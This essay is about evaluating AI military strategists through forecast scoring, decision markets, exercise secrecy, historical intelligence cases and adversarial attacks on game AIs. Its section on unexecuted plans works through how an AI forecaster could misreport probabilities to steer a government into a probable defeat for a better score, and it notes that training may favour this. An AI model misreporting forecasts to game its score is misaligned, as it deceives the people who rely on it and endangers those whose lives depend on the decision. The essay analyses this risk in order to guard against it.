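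Finally, the evaluator can change facts one at a time and see whether the plan changes sensibly. Hua and colleagues cut the German army and navy to about a third of their real size and tripled the French ones. Germany entered the war at about the same point as before, and France was no more willing to declare war. Changing the agents' instructions had a much larger effect. Agents encouraged to be aggressive declared war in the first round, while cautious ones declared none in ten rounds. The researchers ran each version only a few times. Still, a planner that responds to the tone of its orders but ignores the size of the armies has a serious fault, and an evaluator can find it without knowing how the altered war would have ended.

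The evaluator can also change something that should not matter, such as the countries' names. If the AI strategist plans much better with the real names, it is probably using hindsight. If it plans equally well with both, it may have recognised the campaign despite the changed names, so the evaluator should also try versions in which the remembered plan would fail. Twenty versions of one campaign cannot replace twenty different campaigns, but the evaluator can use them to check whether the system contradicts itself.

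## Scoring the AI's forecasts

Unlike historical replays, forecasts of future events can test an AI strategist without risk of leakage. They can also build a record in peacetime, or early in a war, long before anyone knows who will win.

A campaign plan depends on many claims with deadlines, for example that troops will take a bridge within 72 hours, or that an ally will grant basing rights by the tenth day. The evaluator can ask the system for the probability of each claim, then check at the deadline whether the claim came true. This works even if nobody can follow the system's reasoning.

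The forecasts have to be numbers, because people interpret phrases like "a fair chance" differently. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in a report that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were favourable, but the general who wrote the report later said he had expected readers to take it as "not too good".

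### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts, so that those given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. To be useful, a forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to tell likelier events from less likely ones. If 30 per cent of assaults on bridges succeed, a forecaster who gives every assault a 30 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help commanders choose which bridge to attack.

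The Brier score reflects both qualities. For one forecast, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The evaluator averages this over many forecasts, and a lower score is better. Answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. If 30 per cent of bridge assaults succeed, giving each one a 30 per cent chance scores 0.21 on average. A forecaster who can identify the half with no chance and the half with a 60 per cent chance, and gives those probabilities, scores 0.12 on average.

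Here is an example with five claims from one invented plan, for which both the AI strategist and a human staff gave probabilities.

| Claim | Happened? | AI's forecast | AI's squared error | Staff's forecast | Staff's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops take the bridge within 72 hours | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| The ally grants basing rights by day 10 | No | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
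| The enemy reserve moves north by day 3 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The captured port reopens by day 14 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| The enemy asks for a ceasefire by day 30 | No | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.188 | | 0.190 |

The AI and the staff are practically tied, and most of the AI's error comes from the ally's refusal. If the ally had agreed, the AI would have scored 0.068 and the staff 0.150. Five claims are too few to show which forecasts better.

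The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster's real estimate is q and it reports p, its expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. A system that estimates 70 per cent but reports 90 to seem decisive has an expected score of 0.25 instead of 0.21. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) calls a scoring rule "strictly proper" if only an accurate report of the forecaster's belief gives the best expected score.

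The evaluator should write the questions, because an AI that chooses its own could fill its record with easy ones. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, so forecasters have to be compared with each other. The staff should therefore answer the same questions as the AI.

It also helps to score claims about the planner's own troops separately from claims about the enemy and the ally. A planner that has forecast the capture of a bridge within 72 hours can make the capture more likely by sending an extra brigade, even if the campaign needs that brigade elsewhere. It has much less control over what the enemy and the ally do.

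### How many questions it takes

To compare two forecasters, the evaluator subtracts one's squared error from the other's on each question and averages the differences. Suppose the true average difference is 0.02 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, using a two-sided test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the number of questions needed is

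n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 440.

A gap of 0.02 is realistic. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many questions.

An evaluator can collect 440 forecasts in months, whereas 440 campaigns would take centuries. But the formula assumes that the forecasts are independent, and those from the same plan are correlated. For example, if the bridge holds out, the port will probably reopen late too. Suppose each plan supplies 20 forecasts, and the differences in squared error have a correlation of 0.3 within a plan. Those 20 forecasts provide about as much information as three independent ones, so the evaluator would need nearly 150 plans.

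Most of the questions should therefore come from unrelated events around the world, such as whether a government renews a basing agreement or a ceasefire lasts the month. This gives the evaluator a larger sample, but the questions are less relevant to the plan the government wants to judge.

### How well officials and analysts forecast

The AI strategist's score needs a human score for comparison, and human forecasters' records differ widely. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) found very good calibration and discrimination in 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

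Some of those forecasts may have been easy. One example in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Few countries do so in any six-month period, so a forecaster can usually get such questions right without knowing much about the countries. Earlier research had found that experts forecast poorly, but Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, worried that the two sets of results were not comparable.

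In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found much worse judgement. He surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 estimates of the chance that a statement was true. When they gave a 90 per cent chance, the statement was true only 57 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most would have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question, which scores 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

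Jeffrey Friedman had some officials, chosen at random, spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower is better). This was a clear improvement, but still worse than they would have scored by always answering 50 per cent.

In another experiment, half the officials estimated the chance that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, and half estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110 per cent. An evaluator can run the same check on an AI strategist by asking in one session for the chance that the enemy reserve will go north, and in another for the chance that it will not.

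The Canadian analysts, unlike these officials, were underconfident. They were specialists writing considered reports, while the officials were quickly answering 30 to 40 questions on many subjects, mostly about present facts rather than the future. Jeffrey Friedman therefore treats his results as a measure of intuition. Comparing an AI strategist with officers who answer in a hurry may make the AI look better than it is. A fair comparison needs trained forecasters with time to think, but most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

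An AI strategist would also forecast whether its own plans will succeed, and people do this badly. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* scored medical researchers on trials they were running. On average they gave their trials a 72 per cent chance of finishing on time, but only 13 per cent did. Their Brier score on this question was 0.52, about twice as bad as answering 50 per cent every time. A military staff may be just as optimistic about its own plan, so the evaluator should also ask for forecasts from officers who did not write it.

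### AI against people in 2026

AI systems have become very good at ordinary forecasting questions. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an online contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. It was the first time an AI had won. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard for 20 August, when an AI was in first place and people were in second and third. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

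The winner of a large contest usually owes something to luck, so a comparison between fixed teams is more informative. Metaculus ran one on questions from May to August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, on Metaculus's own scale. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94 per cent of the time.

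This does not prove that the teams were equal. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals answered only 99 of the 297 questions in the spring round. With 99 questions and the same standard deviation of 0.15, the difference in Brier scores would have to be at least 0.042, about twice the gap in the earlier calculation, for an evaluator to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

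Scores also varied widely within each group in the summer. Four of the ten professionals beat every AI system, and a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. A government should therefore score the system it plans to use, because it can learn little about the other systems from the results of the best ten.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result from another test, ForecastBench, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all came from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because its professionals and AI systems forecast the same events at the same time.

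Some ForecastBench questions also came with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. *The copier line* found that none of 527 forecasters, human or machine, could be shown to beat the price they had seen. A system could therefore do well on these questions by copying the price. No market quotes a price on where an enemy general will send the reserve, so an evaluator should use questions without published odds.

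The questions are also very different from those a strategist faces in war. A typical one in the spring round was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Tesla publishes its past deliveries and does not change its production to mislead forecasters, whereas an enemy army hides its strength and may try to deceive anyone predicting its moves.

### Forecasts about plans nobody carries out

An AI strategist that compares three courses of action gives each a probability of success. The government carries out only one, so nobody learns whether the other two forecasts were right. All three are conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a particular action. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts conditional forecasts first among the challenges that remain now that AI matches top human forecasters on traditional questions.

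Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a commander. Suppose the system gives a river crossing an 80 per cent chance of success if the government orders it. This may be correct only because the government would wait until scouts had found the far bank empty. If it didn't wait, the chance might be 50 per cent. The results of crossings that governments order would keep matching the 80 per cent figure, but that figure is the wrong one for deciding whether to cross without scouting.

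Scoring only the plan that the government carries out can also reward dishonesty. Suppose the government must fight and will choose whichever of two plans has the higher stated chance of success. The system estimates a 60 per cent chance for Plan A and 10 per cent for Plan B. If it reports these figures, the government chooses Plan A, and the system's expected Brier score is 0.24. If it instead reports 25 per cent for Plan A and 30 per cent for Plan B, the government chooses Plan B, and the expected score improves to 0.13. The system gets a better score by steering the government into a probable defeat, because Plan B's outcome is easier to predict.

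This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone. If developers train it to improve its score on the plans that governments carry out, training may favour this behaviour. A government that buys whichever system has the best score could make the same mistake.

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed. Experts bet on the result of each possible action. The decision-maker then uses the market's forecasts to choose an action, and bets on the other actions are cancelled. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule can guarantee that every expert does best by being honest.

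In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues extended this result by proving that a strictly proper decision market is possible only if every action has some chance of being chosen. If an action has no chance, nobody will observe its outcome, so no score can depend on whether the forecast for it was right.

Their solution is to choose partly at random and divide the score by the probability of the action chosen. Suppose the government takes the plan with the higher forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other plan 5 per cent of the time. When it takes the less favoured plan, the system's squared error counts 20 times, which exactly makes up for how rarely this happens. The system's expected score is then the sum of its expected errors on both plans, whichever one the government favours. Honest forecasts give 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 and the dishonest ones give 0.49, so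 the system now gets a lower expected error by forecasting honestly.

In war, this would mean sometimes carrying out a plan that the government believes is worse. The average chance of winning would fall only slightly, from 60 to 57.5 per cent. But in one campaign out of 20, the government would send its troops to carry out a plan with a 10 per cent chance of success just to keep its forecaster honest, which no government could defend to the soldiers or their families.

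Making the random choice rarer does not solve the problem. If the government randomly chose the worse plan once in 1,000 campaigns, it would have to multiply the score by 1,000 when it did, and it would probably never fight enough campaigns for this to happen. Chen and colleagues show that the most a decision-maker might have to pay the experts grows without limit as the chance of choosing any one action approaches zero.

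Choosing at random does no harm in a simulation. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used scoring rules of this kind to train simulated agents. An evaluator could do the same with an AI strategist in wargames, provided the system cannot tell those games from real planning. In a real campaign, commanders could choose at random between two supply routes that look about equally good. This would make forecasts about supply routes more trustworthy, but would help little with forecasts used to decide whether to invade.

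The government could also ask the AI only for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that, under fairly broad conditions, a decision-maker who never chooses at random can still reward a single expert so that the expert does best by recommending the action the decision-maker would prefer. The reward depends on how the chosen action turns out, so scoring an AI strategist this way would again rely on the few results that real campaigns supply.

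A simpler precaution is to seal the forecasts until commanders have chosen a plan, so that the forecasts cannot affect the choice. However, commanders then cannot use them when they most need them. The AI strategist could still influence the choice through the plans it wrote, so the sealed forecasts should also come from people or systems that did not help write those plans.

### From predicting events to choosing actions

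*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years, and found that forecasting skill was "surprisingly consistent over time". Planners need this skill to anticipate the enemy, so a poor forecasting record is a strong reason to distrust an AI strategist. A good record is weaker evidence in its favour, because planning also requires other skills.

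A planner has to come up with options, a skill that answering somebody else's forecasting questions doesn't test. A system might correctly predict that every frontal attack on a fortified line will fail, and still never propose landing troops behind it.

Planning is harder still because the enemy reacts, and people have found opponents' decisions difficult to predict. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes research in which forecasts of decisions in eight conflicts were right 32 per cent of the time, or 46 per cent when experts systematically compared each conflict with similar past ones. AI systems may do better, but forecasting tournaments about elections and car sales cannot show whether they do.

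*Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), an Economist article published in the Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, raises the question of whether prediction has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. An opponent can create such a limit deliberately. If an enemy commander tosses a coin to decide which of two river crossings to defend, even a perfect forecaster can only give each crossing a 50 per cent chance and will score 0.25. A good strategist can still prepare for this enemy, for example by keeping a force where it can quickly reach either crossing, but its forecasting score would not show how well it had planned.

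An evaluator can use wargames to test how closely skill at forecasting is related to skill at strategy. AI strategists would forecast the enemy's moves before each game, and the evaluator would check whether the better forecasters also won more often against a range of opponents. This would take many systems, because even with 20, the correlation between forecasting scores and win rates would have to be at least 0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Different versions of one company's model would not count as independent systems.

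## Testing without teaching the opponent

The tests that give the best evidence about an AI strategist can also show a rival how the AI fights. A government can keep the AI's forecasts secret, but a rival can photograph an exercise at sea and record its radio traffic. After observing enough exercises, the rival may know how to beat the plans that the evaluator has come to trust.

### What a rival can learn

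An exercise shows a rival the forces involved, such as the number of drones and how far they fly, though satellites would show much of this anyway. It also shows tactics, such as how far apart the ships sail. Several exercises together can reveal the AI's habits, such as feinting before every river crossing. These habits can stay useful to a rival for longer than the other details, because the AI may repeat them in a new campaign with different forces. The worst leak is the model itself, because a rival that steals the stored numbers that determine the AI's behaviour can play millions of private games against it without watching any exercises.

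A rival exploits a known pattern by working out the best reply to it. Suppose the AI must cross a river in the north or the south, and the enemy can defend only one crossing. Crossing in the south succeeds 90 per cent of the time if undefended and 30 per cent if defended; in the north, the figures are 70 and 10 per cent. The table compares two enemies. One tosses a coin to decide which crossing to defend, and the other knows the AI's habits but not its choice on the day.

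| How the AI chooses | Success if the enemy guesses | Success if the enemy knows the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Always south | 60% | 30% |
| South 80% of the time | 56% | 38% |
| South 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |

Always crossing in the south is the best policy against an enemy that doesn't know about it and the worst against one that does. The enemy can learn it from a few crossings. If it initially thinks "always south" and "chosen by coin toss" are equally likely, three southern crossings in a row make the odds eight to one in favour of "always south".

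### Japan's manoeuvres of 1930 and 1933

The Japanese navy held Grand Manoeuvres every third year. In 1930 it played down their size, but an American radio station on Guam intercepted about 500 encrypted messages, according to NSA's *Pearl Harbor Review* (2021). Cryptanalysts in Washington could read most of them because American agents had secretly photographed the fleet's code book in the Japanese consulate in New York.

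The messages showed that Japan had mobilised its entire fleet and the bases ashore, and that it had made an "excellent estimate" of War Plan Orange, the American plan for a war with Japan. According to *The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis*, a history from a US cryptologic journal, the Japanese rehearsed capturing Guam and the Philippines and staged a mock American carrier raid on Tokyo. By holding a realistic exercise, Japan revealed both its own plan and how well it understood the American one.

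The Americans were slow to use this. Lieutenant Joseph Wenger's report on the manoeuvres is dated July 1931, more than a year after they ended, and by then Japan had replaced the stolen code. Wenger therefore set out to follow the 1933 manoeuvres without reading any messages. His operators recorded which stations called each other, on which frequencies and how often, a method called traffic analysis. Before the main manoeuvres began, the Guam station had worked out how Japan had organised its whole navy for them. Messages decrypted over the next three years confirmed Wenger's report on the 1933 manoeuvres. So encrypting an exercise's messages does not hide who reports to whom.

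The 1933 study also found that the Japanese knew about the interception and had taken new precautions. Parker (2013), in *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, describes countermeasures against an American listening ship, the *Goldstar*. In 1934 the Japanese went further, assigning call signs at random and changing them at least monthly, cutting their transmitters' power, switching frequencies in the middle of messages and keeping the fleet close to shore. The Americans intercepted little, although they could still locate the main force.

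Japan may have had another reason to tighten its communications. In 1931 Herbert Yardley, who had run an American codebreaking office, published a book revealing that the United States had read Japan's diplomatic messages during the naval talks of 1921–22. The cryptologic history also treats the book as a cause of the change, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the discovery that Americans were listening to the exercises.

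What the Americans learned from the manoeuvres later misled them. According to a U.S. Naval Institute account of the Pearl Harbor attack, exercises since 1927 had shown Japan keeping its main fleet in home waters to await an American advance. Admiral Yamamoto proposed the attack in January 1941, and American intelligence did not detect the change of strategy. That November, Japan broadcast radio calls that seemed to come from its carriers. American direction finders traced the calls to Japanese naval bases, where analysts expected the carriers to be. The trick worked partly because years of genuine exercises had prepared the Americans to believe it. An AI strategist that learns about an enemy from the enemy's exercises could be deceived in the same way.

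### The Mark 6 exploder

The US Navy made the opposite mistake with the Mark 6, a device for setting off torpedoes. Older devices detonated the torpedo when it hit a ship's side, where the armour was. The Mark 6 was meant to sense the ship's magnetic field and explode the torpedo under the keel, breaking the ship in two.

The Navy tested it on a real target in May 1926 and did not do so again before the war. Sources disagree about the result of that test. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, records that the first shot sank an old submarine. A U.S. Naval Institute article by the museum curator Frank Blazich reports that there were two shots and the first failed to explode. Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* also counts one failure and one success. Using the same kind of confidence bound as for campaigns, one success in two tries rules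 out only success rates below about 2.5 per cent.

The Bureau of Ordnance kept the Mark 6 magnetic exploder so secret that the fleet did not know it existed until 1941. Torpedoes carried a dummy version, and even the workers who made the real one had only a vague idea of its purpose. The secrecy protected little, since Britain, Germany and Italy all had magnetic exploders before the Second World War. In 1939 the Navy's torpedo station reported that some exploders were going off too early. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that the station's engineers were not testing the device properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

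Combat then exposed one fault after another. Submarines' Mark 14 torpedoes ran about ten feet too deep, often too far below the target for the exploder to work. After crews corrected for this in August 1942, many torpedoes exploded before reaching the target, about 10 per cent by submariners' estimate and no more than 2 per cent by the Bureau's. Admiral Nimitz ordered crews to switch off the magnetic feature in mid-1943. The order is dated 24 July in the official history, but 24 June by Blazich and by Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*. Torpedoes now had to explode on contact, and many did not, because a direct hit could jam the firing pin. The crew of the submarine *Tinosa* claimed 12 hits on one tanker in July 1943, most of which were duds. The Navy had a reliable fix by October.

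Secrecy was only one cause. The official history also cites the device's complexity and tests that were nearly all done at the same magnetic latitude, although the earth's magnetic field varies by location. The depth fault, which was unrelated to the secret exploder, stayed hidden because the instrument that recorded a torpedo's depth made the same error as the mechanism that controlled it. Cox emphasises cost, since each torpedo was worth about $160,000 in 2017 dollars and the Navy did not want to destroy any.

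Japan showed that a navy could keep a weapon secret and still test it properly. Its crews fired the long-range Type 93 torpedo at real target ships. When an informant described the weapon in 1940, the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance did not believe the report. Target ships don't have to react like an enemy, but an AI strategist needs opponents who try to outwit it, and a secret programme may struggle to find enough good ones.

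### When to use a secret

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied when to risk a secret advantage, such as a broken code or a double agent, that the enemy may discover once it is used. He illustrated the choice with a dice game in which a player pays to keep waiting for a better roll. On average, a player who accepts any roll wins $7, one who waits for at least a three wins $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3. The best policy is to use the advantage once the stakes reach a threshold set below the highest possible stakes.

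Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into computers. It has these variables:

- Stealth (S) is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner uses it now.
- Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner does not use it.
- The discount rate (w) is the value today of a gain worth 1 next year, typically about 0.9.
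- The threshold (T) is the lowest stakes at which the owner will use the resource.

If q is the chance that the stakes reach T in a given year, and G is their average size when they do, the resource is worth

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

The owner should choose the threshold T that makes V largest. Suppose P is 0.8, S is 0.4, w is 0.9, and the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. The best threshold is 3, which gives a V of 5.77. The owner would then use the resource in two years out of three for as long as it lasts. If the stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold is 8, and the owner uses the resource in half of all years. If S also falls to 0.1, the best threshold rises to 16, and the owner uses it in one year out of three. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that the owner has more reason to wait when Stealth is low, when Persistence is high, and when large stakes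 are rare but very large.

A war matters far more than any exercise, so under the model it seems better to hide an AI strategist's best methods until a war. But a system that its developers replace every year has little Persistence unless the new version has the same habits, and there is less to gain from hiding methods that will soon be obsolete. Axelrod also noted in 1979 that if a secret loses value with time, a long peace gives its owner a reason to use it early, for example to influence what a rival spends on defence.

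A more serious limitation for an evaluator is that the model assumes the owner knows the resource works. Under that assumption, the Mark 6 would have looked like an excellent secret to save for a war. If an untested device has only a 50 per cent chance of working, and a test would let engineers fix it, the test is worth running unless it reveals enough to cut the device's value by more than half.

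Axelrod also concluded that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large, because that is when the opponent has most reason to use what it has been saving. An AI that predicted a rival's moves well through ten quiet years may therefore do much worse on the first day of a war.

Governments also reveal weapons on purpose, to deter enemies or reassure allies. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that in a long peacetime competition, states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and doubt that the adversary can counter it. A government can duplicate an AI strategist cheaply by training another, but if both have the same habits, a rival that has learned to counter one can probably counter the other.

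Reviewing this work in *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) suggests that a government could show what a weapon can do but hide the technical details. For an AI strategist, this could mean publishing its win rate against human staffs while keeping the games secret. Holmes also objects that weapons too secret to practise with tend to perform badly because their users never become expert, which supports the lesson of the Mark 6.

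### What opponents did to game-playing AIs

Matches against game-playing programs since 2018 show that results depend heavily on what opponents know. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar played the war game StarCraft II on a public server, against people who had agreed that they might face it but did not know when they were. It ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. Anonymity made the ranking a fair measure of its strength against people playing normally, but gave them little chance to look for its weaknesses.

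In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0, using a different version of the program in every game. One of them, Grzegorz Komincz, won a live match against a new version the following month. He kept landing troops near its base, which repeatedly drew its army back. The new version could also see less of the map at once, so his experience with the program may not have been the only reason he won.

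OpenAI let the public play against its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, for four days in April 2019. The program won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games between them, and some found methods that worked repeatedly. The average would be misleading for a government whose enemy found such a method, because the enemy would keep using it.

The researchers who beat the Go program KataGo had far more access. They trained their attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, which they could query as often as they liked. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and a human expert learned to carry it out unaided. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for such programs. These stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat each of the defended programs in more than three quarters of games.

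A rival that only watches exercises learns less than any of these opponents, because it cannot choose the situations or try again. The results are therefore closer to a worst case for observed exercises. They are a more realistic guide to what would happen if a rival stole the model.

### The cost of four observed exercises

Letting a rival observe a few exercises could erase the AI's advantage. Suppose the AI's plans would win 70 per cent of campaigns against that rival, a human staff's plans would win 60 per cent, and each observed exercise lowers the AI's win rate by 3 percentage points. The AI's rate would fall to 61 per cent after three exercises and 58 per cent after four, below the human staff's.

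Four exercises are also far too few to show that the advantage existed. Even if the evaluator already knew the staff's figure, they would need about 180 results for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 60 and 70 per cent.

The evaluator might not notice the loss, either. Opponents in an exercise usually come from the evaluator's own country or its allies, and they may not have studied the AI as the rival has. The AI could keep winning 70 per cent of exercises while its chance of beating the rival fell to 58 per cent.

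The figure of 3 points is invented, and the real loss would vary between exercises. One exercise might reveal the most important habit, leaving little for later ones to reveal. Rivals also study human staffs. If the human staff lost 1 point per exercise, the AI's advantage would last until the fifth exercise. But human officers change jobs every few years, while an AI keeps its habits until someone retrains it.

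### Closed trials, random choices and held-back versions

A government can test the AI in secret, make its choices harder to predict, or show one version and save another for war. All three limit what a rival can learn, but they affect independent scrutiny differently.

| Method | What a watching rival learns | What independent critics can check |
|---|---|---|
| Open exercise | Forces, tactics and, over time, the decision pattern | Most of what happened |
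| Closed trial | Little, unless someone leaks it | Only what the government releases |
| Random choices | The range of plans and how often the AI uses each | The policy, if the government publishes it |
| Held-back version | The habits of the version on show | The version on show, but not the one for war |

Closed trials reveal the least to an opponent, but they also get the least outside scrutiny. The government could admit a few outside reviewers with security clearance, and publish the full records once it retires the version tested. The physicist who visited in 1939 quickly found the device's faults, but correcting them was left to the people responsible for it. Reviewers of an AI strategist would therefore need, as well as access, the power to delay its adoption until it had passed a new test.

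Random choices need less secrecy. In the river example, the AI could announce that it would toss a coin, and the enemy still could not push the AI's success rate below 50 per cent. Only the result of the toss has to stay secret, so critics could examine the policy in full. Against an enemy who was only guessing, however, tossing a coin lowers the AI's success rate by 10 percentage points. Finding the right probabilities is also much harder for a whole campaign than for two crossings, and a commander may be unwilling to send troops north because of a coin toss. Random choices also cannot hide a weakness common to all the AI's plans, such as a shortage of fuel trucks.

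A held-back version surprises the enemy only if it differs from the public one, and the more it differs, the less the public record applies to it. Suppose versions trained in the same way have win rates that vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even if the evaluator knew that the public version won exactly 70 per cent of the time, the held-back one could plausibly win anywhere from 56 to 84 per cent. That is 14 points either way, more than the AI's assumed 10-point advantage over the human staff, so the held-back version needs closed trials of its own. The KataGo attack also worked on other programs, which suggests that the held-back version may share the public version's worst weaknesses.

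Whichever method the government chooses, the evaluator can measure how much an exercise gives away. Parker describes a similar check in a 1929 US Navy exercise, when codebreakers assigned to one side read all of the other side's messages, so the Navy learned of the weakness before a war. An evaluator could give one team only what a rival could observe from an exercise and ask it to train an opponent for the AI. A second team would do the same with equal resources but without the observations. If the AI wins 70 per cent of wargames against the uninformed opponent and 67 per cent against the informed one, the exercise has lowered its win rate by about 3 percentage points. Software can play thousands of these games in private, so the evaluator can measure even a small difference. However, a rival with a spy inside the programme would learn more than the informed team did.

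## When old evidence stops counting

An AI strategist's record loses value with age, partly because opponents learn from its exercises and even more from its wars. Weapons also change, and a plan that worked before cheap drones arrived may fail now. Developers replace the AI too, which leaves the government with the record of a system it no longer uses.

An opponent who adapts will counter whatever worked last time, which usually lowers the AI's chances of success. New weapons may help either side. A new version of the AI may plan better or worse than the old one, but the government can test it in advance, which it can't do with a future opponent.

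### Luttwak's paradox

In *Strategy*, a talk on his book of the same name, the strategist Edward Luttwak (2002) argues that success in war tends to undo itself. He says a company with a good product can usually build on its success by doing the same thing on a larger scale, whereas a country that keeps winning in the same way reaches a "culminating point" and then collapses, because "your very victory evokes reactions". Neutral countries start to fear the winner, and its defeated enemies find allies. Luttwak sees the same pattern in individual weapons. If someone invented an antitank weapon that nothing could counter, armies would stop using tanks, and the weapon would have no targets.

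If Luttwak is right, a perfect record can hide a falling chance of success. Suppose an AI strategist has an 80 per cent chance of winning its first campaign, and each victory lowers its chance in the next by 10 percentage points. After three straight wins, it has only a 50 per cent chance of winning the fourth.

Luttwak gives the direction of the change but not its speed. He offers no way to locate the culminating point in advance, and afterwards almost any defeat that follows a victory seems to fit the theory. Another problem, raised in a foreword published by the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, is where the logic of policy fits in if war has a logic of its own. Luttwak does allow that leaders can stop in time, though he thinks few manage it while they are being applauded. An evaluator who wants to know how quickly a record becomes outdated needs measurements.

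### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

Some of the best measurements come from Excalibur, a GPS-guided American artillery shell that can cost $100,000. Russian forces learned to disrupt it with electronic warfare, for example by transmitting false position signals that overpower the weak ones from satellites.

In written testimony to a US House subcommittee, Patt (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, 2024) put Excalibur's success rate at 70 per cent when Ukraine first used it and 6 per cent six weeks later. He gave the same percentages in his spoken testimony but said the fall took "a few months", according to Defense One's *Another US precision-guided weapon falls prey to Russian electronic warfare, US says* (2024). Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post describe a fall from over 50 per cent in early 2023 to under 10 per cent several months later.

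The table converts each account into a half-life, the time the success rate took to halve, assuming it fell at a constant percentage rate.

| Account | Fall in success rate | Time taken | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt, written | 70% to 6% | 6 weeks | 12 days |
| Patt, spoken | 70% to 6% | "A few months" (taken as 3) | 26 days |
| Ukrainian assessments | 50% to 10% | "Several months" (taken as 6) | 11 weeks |

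In every account the shell stopped working, but the longest half-life is more than six times the shortest. Patt took his figures from Jack Watling of RUSI, a British defence institute, so the first two rows are not independent. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 70 and 6 per cent figures and places the low point at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. The Ukrainian assessments rest on direct observation, but by their own account crews fired far fewer shells later on and nobody saw where many of them landed. Guided shells from other Western countries, including some that do not use GPS, also became less effective, and the Post could not establish why.

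The accuracy of other weapons changed differently. Ukraine began dropping JDAMs, bombs with GPS guidance kits, in February 2023, and their accuracy fell within weeks. The manufacturer supplied better guidance in May, the Russians responded, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, though it was above 60 per cent for much of the year. The smaller GBU-39 bomb, which arrived that November, hit its target almost 90 per cent of the time when dropped from aircraft.

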